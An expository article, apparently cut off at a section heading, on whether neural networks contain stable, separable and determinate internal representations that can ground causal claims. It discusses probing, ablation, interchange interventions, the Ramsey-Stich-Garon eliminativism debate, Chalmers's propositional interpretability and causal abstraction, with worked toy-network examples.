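# Whether stable internal representations can ground causal claims about what neural networks do

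## Representations, interventions and causal claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers look for the parts or states of a network responsible for some behaviour and describe their findings in causal terms. They might say that a chatbot declined a request because of a certain pattern in its internal activity, or that a handful of components together complete a sentence with the right name. Such claims seem to assume that the network has a particular internal state, that researchers can distinguish it from similar states, and that it has the same effects whenever it recurs. Researchers disagree about whether real networks contain such states and whether causal claims need them.

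Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine scientists who could record a brain's activity in any detail and alter it at will, and ask what work would remain before they could explain thought. Researchers who study artificial networks already have this access, within the limits of their computing resources. They can read and overwrite every number in the system, but they still disagree about which numbers, in which combination, caused what.

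### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes in a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights that stay fixed after training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, one for each neuron, or unit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a chain from input to output, a(l) = f(a(l−1)), where the activations at layer l are a function of those at the layer before.

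A layer of 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron, for instance 0.6 to one, 0.8 to another and 0 to the rest. If those two neurons have activations of 5 and 10, the activation along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A single neuron corresponds to the direction that gives it a weight of 1 and all others 0.

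Most language models are transformers, which keep a separate list of activations for each position in the text, meaning each word or word-piece. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, combines information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the position's activations. For example, a head may carry information about a sentence's subject to the position where the model has to produce the verb. Each layer has many heads, so a researcher can switch off just one of them.

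*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that neurons and heads, the obvious candidates for the parts of an explanation, often fail to match any one function. Many researchers now suppose that a network stores its features "in superposition", as directions that are nearly at right angles to one another and each involve many neurons. People use "feature" both for the direction and for what the direction is about, so the paper recommends the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle (the neuron, the direction) and its content (French text, the Golden Gate Bridge). Here, "feature" means a proposed vehicle, which is a direction, or a subspace made of several directions, that is supposed to carry one concept. A feature is a representation only if it carries information and the network uses that information in producing its output,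 so calling it a representation is partly a causal claim.

### What it takes for a state to be a cause

Most of this research relies, openly or not, on the interventionist idea of cause, in which A causes B if some change to A alone would change B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle drop and also brings on a storm, so a falling needle is good reason to expect a storm. Pushing the needle down by hand does nothing to the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(low reading) for a low reading that someone has set rather than observed. A storm is more likely than usual given a low reading, but not given do(low reading).

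The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock give four conditions for an intervention to count as acting on A alone. First, the intervention must by itself fix the value of A. Second, it must not affect B by a route that bypasses A, as happens when giving patients a useless drug helps them through a placebo effect. Third, nothing that causes the intervention may affect B by some other route. An experimenter who sets a barometer's needle according to the air pressure violates this condition, because the pressure also affects the weather. Fourth, all other causes of B must keep their values, except those on the path from A to B.

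Some conditions for a clean intervention are easy to meet in a neural network. Overwriting an activation cancels whatever the earlier layers computed for it, so the intervention alone fixes the value. A researcher who chooses the new value without regard to the prompt also avoids confusing the intervention's effect with the prompt's other effects on the output. Leaving every other cause unchanged is much harder, because editing a direction changes all the neurons that the direction runs through, and perhaps several other features that also affect the output.

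Under this definition, the size of A's effect is the difference between B under one setting of A and B under another. In a non-linear system, that difference depends on the values of B's other causes, so an effect size holds only for particular background conditions. Changing A can also leave B unchanged even though A affects B. This happens if A raises B directly and lowers it by the same amount through an intermediate C. The direct effect then shows only when the experimenter also holds C fixed.

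### Probing, ablation and interchange interventions

A very small network is enough to show how the main techniques differ. It has one input x, two hidden units that each copy it, and an output that copies the first:

h1 = x, h2 = x, output = h1.

Researchers use probing to find out what information a set of activations contains. They train a second, usually simple model, the probe, to predict some property of the input from the activations. In the toy network, a probe recovers x perfectly from both h1 and h2, although h2 has no connection to the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a slightly more complex case, a network that adds three numbers i, j and k, with one hidden unit that holds i + j, one that holds k and one that holds the whole sum. Probes recover i + j and k without error, but the output depends only on the unit that holds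 the whole sum, so it would be wrong to conclude from the probes that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. More accurate probing would not prevent this mistake, since these probes are already perfect.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and observing how the output changes. In the toy network, setting h2 to zero leaves the output at x, while setting h1 to zero makes the output zero. The result can depend on the replacement value. Some researchers use zero, while others use the component's average over many inputs or its value on another randomly chosen input. If x averages 3 and the current input is also 3, replacing h1 with its average changes nothing, even though h1 is the output's only cause. Experimenters therefore ablate over many inputs and report an average effect.

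An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, gives a component the value it would have had on a different input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the input the network runs on the "base" and the input that supplies the inserted value the "source". With x = 2 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping in h1 from the source changes the output from 2 to 5, while swapping in h2 leaves it at 2. The inserted value is always one that the component takes on some real input, whereas an arbitrary zero may not be.

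More importantly, an interchange intervention can test a prediction about what a component represents, whereas an ablation mostly tests whether the component matters. Suppose we hypothesize that a network adding three numbers stores the sum of the first two at some location. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6), the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Any other result counts against the hypothesis, even if the intervention changed the output.

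In another example from the 2021 paper, a network adds four numbers, with one hidden unit for the sum of the first pair and one for the sum of the second. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both units have the value 7. Geiger and colleagues used this example to criticize methods that give each unit a single score for its contribution, since both units score 7. Zero ablation also fails to distinguish them, because removing either unit lowers the output from 14 to 7. With (1, 1, 5, 2) as the source input, swapping in its value for the first unit changes the output to 2 + 7 = 9, while swapping in its value for the second leaves the output at 14. The swaps therefore show which pair each unit sums.

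There is some evidence from language models that replacing a property's value with a definite alternative works better than erasing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) scored interventions on completeness, or how thoroughly the edit transforms the representation of the target property, and selectivity, or how little it disturbs other properties. Methods that remove a concept did far worse than methods that change it to another value. No method was reliable across all layers, however, so these interventions only approximate the clean swap in the toy network.

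### General claims and single cases

Philosophers distinguish type causation, which concerns kinds of events ("Drowsy driving causes crashes"), from token causation, which concerns particular events ("The drought caused the famine"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), a prominent view treats them as different relations. Establishing one kind of claim does not settle the other. Drowsy driving causes crashes, but a drowsy driver who crashed last night may have done so because the car skidded on ice.

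Interpretability researchers make both general causal claims, such as "this direction drives refusal", and claims about single cases, such as "this direction caused the model to refuse this request". Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 prompts. After an experimenter ablates a certain direction, it refuses only 40, all of them among the original 90. This result strongly supports the general claim. But only 50 of the original 90 refusals depended on the direction, and we cannot tell from the average alone whether a particular refusal was one of them.

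Joshi and colleagues use refusal to separate three questions, following Pearl's "ladder" of causation. The first is whether certain activations in a layer go together with refusal. If they do, an observer can predict refusal from that layer, but this does not show what the layer does. The second is whether overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses. If it does, the intervention works under the conditions of the test, but this does not show that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards. The third is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that did get round them. The answer applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a further account of how the network works.

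They regard questions of this last sort as largely unverifiable in practice, even though a researcher can run the same prompt through a network twice, altering one activation the second time, and compare the outputs. The comparison is hard to interpret because the researcher has to decide what else should stay at its original value and whether to replace the activation with zero, the average or some other value. Rerunning the network does not show which of these choices is right.

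General claims must also state which cases they cover. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 sets, computed a direction for each, and found that the directions were distinct. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to one another than to those for refusals in which the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. On this evidence, "this direction drives refusal" is too broad as a description of what the model represents. It is more accurate as a description of how interventions affect the model, because steering along the different directions produced the same trade-off, in which more refusals came with more refusals of harmless requests.

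### Three demands on a representation

The question of what a state must be like to figure in causal claims of either kind predates the current research. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked it about human beliefs in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They observed that everyday psychology treats beliefs as discrete, meaningful states that play a causal part in behaviour, and their examples translate into three demands on a network's internal representations.

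A representation should be **stable**, meaning that it keeps the same causal role across inputs, tasks or training runs. These are different requirements, and researchers should specify which one their claim needs. People who remember that the policeman arrested the hippie differ in countless other ways, but a theory of memory treats them as one kind and has laws that apply to all of them.

A representation should be **separable**, meaning it can change while other representations stay the same. For example, Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

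It should also be **determinate** in its effects, meaning that there is a fact about whether it caused a given output. Suppose Inspector Clouseau has one set of beliefs about a closed hotel and another about a cancelled train, and either set would show that the butler is lying. Everyday psychology assumes that he drew the conclusion from one set, the other or both, and that there is normally a fact about which.

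A state can be stable without being separable. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If the output is a fixed linear function of these features, a given change along any direction has the same effect on the output for every input, so each direction is stable. But the features are not separable, because an increase of 1 along any direction lowers the activation along each of the others by 0.5. The three activations always sum to zero, so no edit can change one without changing at least one of the others.

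Conversely, a variable can be separable but not stable across tasks. Suppose the output is s × h, where the type of task sets s to +1 or −1. An experimenter can change h alone, but raising it raises the output in one type of task and lowers it in the other. Its effect on any single input is still determinate, so a claim about a single case can be true even though the general claim "h raises the output" is false.

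Determinacy can fail even when each unit is separable and the rule connecting it to the output never varies. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least one of two units is on, and an input switches on both. As is usual with redundant causes, turning off either unit alone makes no difference, so the simple test of changing one thing at a time identifies no cause.

Researchers hold three views on whether trained networks contain states that satisfy these demands, and on how much it matters. The first, which grew out of the argument by Ramsey and colleagues, is that a network that spreads its information over all its units and weights has no separate states for causal claims to describe. Supporters of causal abstraction, a formal theory of when an algorithm and a network respond alike to matching interventions, believe that such states exist at a higher level of description and that researchers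 can find them using interchange interventions. Others, including Joshi and colleagues, think a causal claim about a network holds only relative to the interventions and inputs that researchers have tried.

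## The argument that distributed networks have no separable causes

Ramsey and colleagues wrote when connectionism, the modelling of thought with neural networks, was changing cognitive science. They argued that if networks of a certain kind are the best account of human memory, then people have no beliefs. This conclusion is a form of eliminativism, the view that some category of things posited by a theory does not exist, as chemists concluded about phlogiston. Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional and took no position on whether human memory works like these networks. Readers who find it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can instead reject the networks as an account of memory, and Ramsey and colleagues expected some opponents of connectionism to do so.

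### Beliefs as separate causes

People usually explain one another's actions by what they believe and want, which philosophers call folk psychology. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory and think it assumes propositional modularity, their term for the view that beliefs are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active. Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose one while keeping the rest. They are semantically interpretable if each has a content and general rules about beliefs mention that content. For example, people who think snow will delay the train, and then learn that it has snowed, typically come to expect a late train. Beliefs are causally active if they produce other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour.

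Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. Each desire would be enough to make her go there. On the everyday view, she may have gone only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though she would otherwise have gone to send the e-mails.

Older models of memory fit this picture easily. In a semantic network, for instance, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the others, or check which nodes became active during a search.

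A better theory does not always eliminate the things the old one described. Copernicus corrected Ptolemy's account of the planets but still accepted that planets exist. Ramsey and colleagues therefore ask whether the new theory contains anything that could be identified with a belief, and they admit that the answer is partly a matter of judgement.

### Two small networks

The argument applies only to networks that spread each piece of information over many weights and units, whose individual hidden units do not stand for anything recognisable, and whose builders offer them as theories of thought itself. The last condition matters because a network could instead describe the hardware that runs a more traditional mental program, and then it would not compete with that program.

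Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its task was to judge whether each of 16 propositions was true. Ten were true ("Dogs have fur") and six were false ("Fish have fleas"). Each proposition is encoded as 16 binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, which gives the network 68 weights. Five biases (constants added to the units' inputs) bring the total to 73 adjustable numbers.

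The network generalised to propositions it had not seen in training, correctly accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". Network B was then trained in the same way on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks ended up with many differences spread across their weights and biases.

### Three charges against the networks

The paper's complaints about these networks are easy to run together, but they concern different things.

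One is that no part of the network stands for a single proposition. Every weight helps to store several of them, and every answer depends on many weights. The input codes bear this out. The first two input units are on for all 16 propositions, and the seventh is on for all six about dogs. The subject and the predicate each add a fixed amount to what a hidden unit receives, so for any hidden unit

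input("Dogs have fur") = input("Dogs have paws") + input("Cats have fur") − input("Cats have paws").

Therefore, no edit to the weights into the hidden layer can change a hidden unit's input for "Dogs have fur" without also changing its input for at least one of the other three. An edit might still change only one of the network's *answers*, because an output can move a little without crossing 0.9 or 0.1, and an editor could compensate by adjusting the weights to the output unit.

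Another complaint is that networks storing the same proposition have nothing in common that a connectionist theory could describe. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, but their weights differ, and the same would be true of any number of other networks trained on slightly different lists. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group. Philosophers would call "believes that dogs have fur" a projectable predicate, meaning one suitable for stating laws. Ramsey and colleagues call the corresponding group of networks "a chaotically disjunctive set", meaning a list of cases with no unifying feature.

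They also claim that, while we can ask whether Inspector Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel or the one about the train, it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition was active when the network gave an answer. In Network A, the same weights and units store all the propositions and take part in every answer, so nothing seems to correspond to one belief being active while another is inactive.

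A network could have one of these problems without the others, and researchers now test for them separately. They try to change one representation alone, compare its role across training runs, and look for the cause that was active when any of several would have been enough to produce the result.

### Where else the beliefs might be

Ramsey and colleagues consider that a discrete code may exist but be hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and no other. They concede that they cannot rule out something similar in their networks, and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument. But they think critics have to give some reason to expect it.

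The authors' own input codes provide a small example of a separable cause. Input units 9 and 10 are off in all 16 original propositions, but "Fish have eggs" turns both on. In Network B, the eight weights leaving these units therefore affect that proposition and none of the other 16. Someone could also add the proposition to Network A by hand, by giving unit 9 the same outgoing weights as unit 14 and setting those of unit 10 to zero. The hidden units would then respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "Fish have fins", so the network would accept the new proposition, and its other 16 answers would stay the same.

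This is a quirk of how the authors coded "eggs", and the edit affects how the network treats the word in general, since it would now answer any sentence about eggs as it answers the one about fins. Still, it is a counterexample, within the authors' own model, to the claim that it makes no sense to ask what stores the added proposition. Researchers have to investigate whether a network has a separable part for some piece of information, even if it stores most things in a distributed way.

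Other critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, which could encode the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such patterns are too brief to be beliefs. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if they haven't thought about it today. A network also has only one activation pattern at a time, so patterns cannot account for the thousands of beliefs a person holds at once.

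A belief might instead be a disposition to produce the right pattern. A network has this disposition even while it is processing something else, just as sugar is soluble even when dry. The authors agree that dispositions last, but deny that they can act separately. Clouseau's belief about the hotel must be able to contribute to one inference and not to another. In a distributed network, the dispositions to respond to different propositions depend on the same weights, and it is unclear what it would mean for only one of them to contribute.

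### Whether shared storage rules out separate effects

The weakest step in the argument is the move from "no separate part stores this" to "this plays no causal role". Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that this step holds only if a representation must occupy a discrete part of the network to have effects, which Ramsey and colleagues never show. Other sciences do not generally impose such a requirement, and a distinct cause in one science can look like an arbitrary collection of parts in another. Geneticists, for example, say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, although the complex chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no special significance in biochemistry.

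Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, attack the same step. They read the argument as assuming that if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, then every representation they encode is active too. They offer a concrete counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network where one can add or delete a single representation.

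A network with two hidden units shows how the assumption could fail. Suppose the units have values h1 and h2 and carry two quantities, A = h1 + h2 and B = h1 − h2. If the output equals A, then B has no effect on it, even though both units are active and B depends on both. With h1 = 5 and h2 = 1, A is 6 and B is 4. Changing both units to 3 reduces B to zero but leaves A and the output at 6.

A defender of the 1990 argument can object that A and B are discrete, since each has its own direction, and that a network with separate directions is not distributed in the intended sense. This objection would preserve the argument but narrow it, because Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that a given network has no separable directions, as well as no separable units or weights. The example also concerns activations, whereas the hardest cases for their critics are beliefs stored in the weights.

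Haybron (2000) argues in *The Causal and Explanatory Role of Information Stored in Connectionist Networks* that if explanations citing particular stored items have a problem, it arises because networks store information superpositionally, putting many items in the same weights, and not because storage is distributed. Suppose one item occupies 50 weights and another occupies a different 50. Both are distributed, but an experimenter could erase either without touching the other. If both items used the same 50 weights, the experimenter could not separate them in this way.

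### What networks with the same belief have in common

The philosopher Andy Clark used cluster analysis to answer the charge that such networks share nothing describable. Cluster analysis groups inputs by how similar their hidden-unit patterns are. Suppose one network gives "Dogs have fur" the pattern (0.9, 0.2), "Cats have fur" (0.8, 0.3) and "Fish have fins" (0.1, 0.9), while another gives them (0.2, 0.9), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1). No proposition has the same pattern in both, but both networks place the two propositions about fur close together and the one about fins far away. The networks share this arrangement, which a list of weights would not reveal.

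Cluster analysis compares the patterns that networks produce while processing inputs, so Ramsey and colleagues could repeat their objection that such patterns come and go while beliefs persist. A shared arrangement of patterns also does not establish a shared cause because, like a successful probe, it shows that activations contain certain information but not that later layers use it.

Paul Smolensky, from whom Ramsey and colleagues took the idea that hidden units are "subsymbolic", proposed in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) that a network's numerical variables correspond to features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use. Two networks could therefore lack any unit for "dog" and still be described in other terms. In *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology* (1991), Smolensky made what he called a case for belief.

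We can easily find some property that Networks A and B share. For example, both satisfy f(w, "Dogs have fur") > 0.9, where f(w, x) is the output of a network with weights and biases w on input x. This is a precise condition on the weights, but it only restates that the networks accept the proposition. To support laws, a shared property would have to let us predict something more, such as how the networks will respond to a new proposition about dogs or to an intervention on their hidden units.

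### Whether common sense requires separate parts

Even if the networks have no discrete parts for beliefs, eliminativism follows only if everyday psychology requires such parts. Egan grants that people treat beliefs as something like distinct inner causes, but denies that they have any view about how a brain or a program realises them. She cites evidence that children have the concepts of belief and desire by age six or seven, and finds no sign that they, or adults, share a theory of the underlying mechanism. On her account, common sense would be wrong about a robot that Martians operate by remote control, since its behaviour does not come from its own inner states, but it would not be wrong about a creature with a distributed memory. Clapin (1991), in *Connectionism Isn't Magic*, similarly argues that we need not give up folk psychology just because we cannot readily identify symbols inside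 a network.

Clark had already taken a more radical view than Egan's. As Stich (1994) explains in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, Clark denied that folk psychology has to treat beliefs as straightforward causes. On this view, having a concept means having a collection of skills that need not share a mechanism. To exclude remote-controlled robots and the like, Clark required a thinker to be able to recognise its own past mistakes in applying a concept, and sometimes to have conscious experiences involving it. Stich objected that his cat would then have no beliefs, which many ordinary people would dispute. He also criticised philosophers, himself included, for making claims about what ordinary people think without doing any empirical work.

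Egan's reply may work for human beliefs, but it is less useful to someone who studies artificial networks. An everyday explanation of why Alice went to the office doesn't have to describe her brain. But a researcher who says that a direction in layer 12 made a model refuse a request has already specified how the cause is realised, and has to show that this direction had the effect.

### Stored and current attitudes in language models

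In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the question its present form by arguing that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, because knowing which concepts are active is not enough. A model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when the proposition is known, the model could be treating it as true, as a goal or as a supposition. To avoid disputes over whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers also allows "generalized" attitudes, which a thermostat could have towards the temperature.

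He distinguishes dispositional attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment. He suggests that a neural network's weights encode dispositional attitudes and its activations encode occurrent ones. Ramsey and colleagues rejected activation patterns as beliefs because beliefs have to last, but occurrent attitudes do not. A state that exists only while a model is producing a particular output may be enough to explain why the model produced it.

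Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether, for instance, there was a black tile on square e4. When the researchers altered the activations to indicate a white tile there, the network made moves better suited to the altered board. This is evidence that a temporary state can represent a particular proposition and affect behaviour accordingly, but it does not show that the network's lasting knowledge of the game consists of separable pieces.

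A network has only one activation pattern at a time, but this is also less of a limitation than it seemed in 1990, because a single pattern can have many components. Chalmers discusses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's activations using a few units out of a very large number. When Anthropic researchers applied one to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 100 of the autoencoder's 34 million units were active at a time. Slightly under half seemed interpretable, although Claude itself interpreted them. Many of the units may correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and some to whole propositions. Chalmers thinks such a method could not give every proposition its own unit, so researchers would also need to learn how a network combines concepts into propositions.

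Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A more ambitious version, "reason logging", would also record which earlier attitudes played a substantial role in forming later ones. For Clouseau, it would have to record whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Chalmers believes a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, but he expects thought logging to take decades and says no broad and reliable technique for it exists yet.

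### Distinct contents without distinct parts

Brains raise the same difficulty. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston criticises the view that different parts of the brain stand for different things and that their interactions carry out the steps of an algorithm. His main example is a study by Mante and colleagues (2013), who showed monkeys moving dots of two colours. Depending on a cue, the monkeys had to respond to either the dots' motion or their colour by looking left or right. Most of the recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice, so the researchers could not assign a separate group of cells to each.

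They instead treated the combined activity of all the cells as a point moving through a space with many dimensions. Motion and colour had different effects on the point's path whichever cue the monkey had seen, but only the feature the cue made relevant pushed the point consistently towards a choice.

Burnston argues that nothing in these results favours one division of the system into parts. We could say that it has one vehicle for motion and another for colour, a single vehicle that varies in two ways, or a single vehicle that varies in three ways and also carries the cue. He still accepts distinct representations, however. He proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each has its own effect on how the whole system's activity develops, and these effects enable the system to do its task. The vehicles can then overlap completely in space, with every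 cell contributing to all of them.

If Burnston is right, Ramsey and colleagues could be right that no part of a network belongs to a single content but wrong that its contents have no separate effects. But his criterion is easier to meet than the one for an internal cause. Changing the colour of the dots changes everything in the brain that responds to colour, so a distinctive result shows that colour matters but not which internal state is responsible. Mante and colleagues investigated how the selection works in an artificial network they had trained on a similar task. They applied brief pulses of motion or colour and watched the activity respond, but these pulses also entered through the network's inputs.

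## The argument from causal abstraction

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a distributed network might contain a discrete code that is hard to see. Causal abstraction defines what such a code would be and provides a method for finding one by intervening inside the network rather than through its inputs. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues use the theory to address an old question in cognitive science about what a physical system must be like to carry out an algorithm. Roughly, they answer that each intermediate step of the algorithm must correspond to something in the system that an experimenter can change separately, and that this change must have the same effects as changing the step in the algorithm.

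On the causal abstraction view, computational explanations are causal explanations given at a chosen level of detail. For example, "stochastic gradient descent", "Adam" and "Adam with a learning rate of 0.001" can all be true descriptions of the same training run, each more specific than the last. Similarly, someone can accept that a network's output results from a long series of multiplications and still claim that it results from comparing two objects.

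### Algorithms as causal models

A causal model consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of certain other variables. Input variables have constant mechanisms, which an experimenter overrides to supply a new input. If there are no loops, we can run the model by starting from the inputs and computing every other variable's value in turn.

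The main example is the hierarchical equality task, which the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two circles and two squares, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a triangle, because both pairs differ. The answer is "no" for two circles and a star with a triangle. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, while pigeons have not succeeded at it. Some psychologists argued that it requires a symbolic system and that neural networks could not generalise correctly on it.

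The obvious algorithm makes two comparisons and then compares the results. With binary inputs x1 to x4, it is the causal model

B1 = 1 if x1 = x2, otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if x3 = x4, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0.

The simplest intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. For example, if B2 is held at 1, it no longer depends on x3 and x4, and C equals B1. The theory also allows more elaborate operations, such as making B2 a different function of the inputs. It requires only that a set of such operations combine as simple interventions do. Two operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and neither may undo the other.

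### When an algorithm and a network match

To compare a network N with an algorithm A, we need two maps. One, τ, translates the network's values into the algorithm's values. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Together they form an exact transformation if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i)).

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The results must be equal. If i only sets the inputs, this requires little more than that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs, and many different algorithms would meet that requirement. The test is stricter when i changes internal variables.

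A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation that assigns each variable of the algorithm a cluster of network variables and a function that computes the variable's value from that cluster. The clusters do not overlap, and some network variables may belong to none. *Causal Abstraction* proves that any such alignment amounts to three operations: dropping the variables outside the clusters, merging each cluster into one variable, and merging values that the algorithm does not distinguish.

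### A worked network

Geiger and colleagues built a small network for hierarchical equality with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The first hidden layer is

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

The sum h1 + h2 is the size of the difference within the first pair, d1, and h3 + h4 is the difference within the second, d2. The remaining layers compute

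output = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99d1 − 0.99d2).

An output of 0 means "same" and a positive output means "different". The preprint of the 2025 paper gives the last two output weights as +0.99, but the network solves the task only with a minus sign, as in the fuller version in *Causal Abstraction*. With a plus sign, two pairs that both differ would produce 1.98 instead of 0.

The proposed alignment assigns h1 and h2 to B1, h3 and h4 to B2, and the output to C. It leaves out the second hidden layer. B1 is 1 when h1 and h2 are equal, which for real inputs happens only when both are zero.

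If the base input is (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match, all four hidden units are 0, and the output is 0, or "same". In the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs, so h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. If we copy h1 and h2 from the source run into the base run, d1 becomes 1 and the output becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "different". This matches the algorithm, in which changing B1 to 0 while B2 stays at 1 changes C to 0.

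Now suppose that h1 alone carries B1. With (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, the objects in the first pair again differ, so the algorithm again predicts "different". But h1 is 0 in both this source and the base, so swapping it leaves the output at "same". We would have missed the mistake with the earlier source, because swapping only h1 from (1, 0, 0, 0) does change the output to 0.01. Unit h1 detects only that the first object has the higher value, so both units are needed to detect whether the objects differ.

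The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of a base and a source. Swapping the pair of units produces the predicted answer in all 256, an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Swapping h1 alone does so in 176, an accuracy of 69%. A swap that had no effect would still match the prediction in half the cases, so the 69% should be compared with 50% rather than with zero.

The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* handles three shapes, which gives 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The paper's accompanying code confirms that the algorithm is an abstraction of that network. This exhaustive check covers only the internal values that some input produces. In the smaller network, for example, no input makes h1 and h2 both 1, so the alignment assigns that state no meaning.

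*Causal Abstraction* also gives a positive reason for treating the pair as the cause, using an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. In the network, h1 = 1 is like crimson and "the first pair differs" is like red, because the output would have been the same if h2 had been 1 instead. By this standard, the more abstract cause is the better one, although no single unit corresponds to it.

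### Changing the coordinates

Geiger and colleagues chose those weights by hand so that each relation would have its own units. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce errors, tends to produce overlapping encodings instead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that has to answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units,

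h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2,

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the input (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for the others, so every answer is correct.

Suppose the algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, and that h1 is supposed to be the first variable. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable should change the answer to "true". Swapping h1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer remains "false". The result is different if we describe the same two activations along axes turned by 20 degrees:

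y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 = x1 and y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2 = x2.

Swapping in y1 from the source and converting back to the original units, h1 and h2, gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. These sum to 1.88, so the answer is now "true". Each unit carries part of both variables, yet an experimenter can change either variable alone.

A change of axes like this is a translation, a one-to-one redescription of a model's variables as new ones. A translation is always an exact transformation. Intervening on a new variable usually means changing several of the old ones together. An algorithm is an "abstraction under translation" of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that network. Geiger and colleagues first propose this as a necessary condition for implementing an algorithm. They then accept it as an adequate minimal definition, even though almost any network can meet it for almost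 any algorithm if the translation is unrestricted.

The argument relies on the interventionist idea of cause. If a translation between the network and an algorithm lets us control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, and change one variable without changing the others, then we can use it to work out what would happen under any of those changes. An interventionist has no further test that could show the variables are not causes.

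### Distributed alignment search

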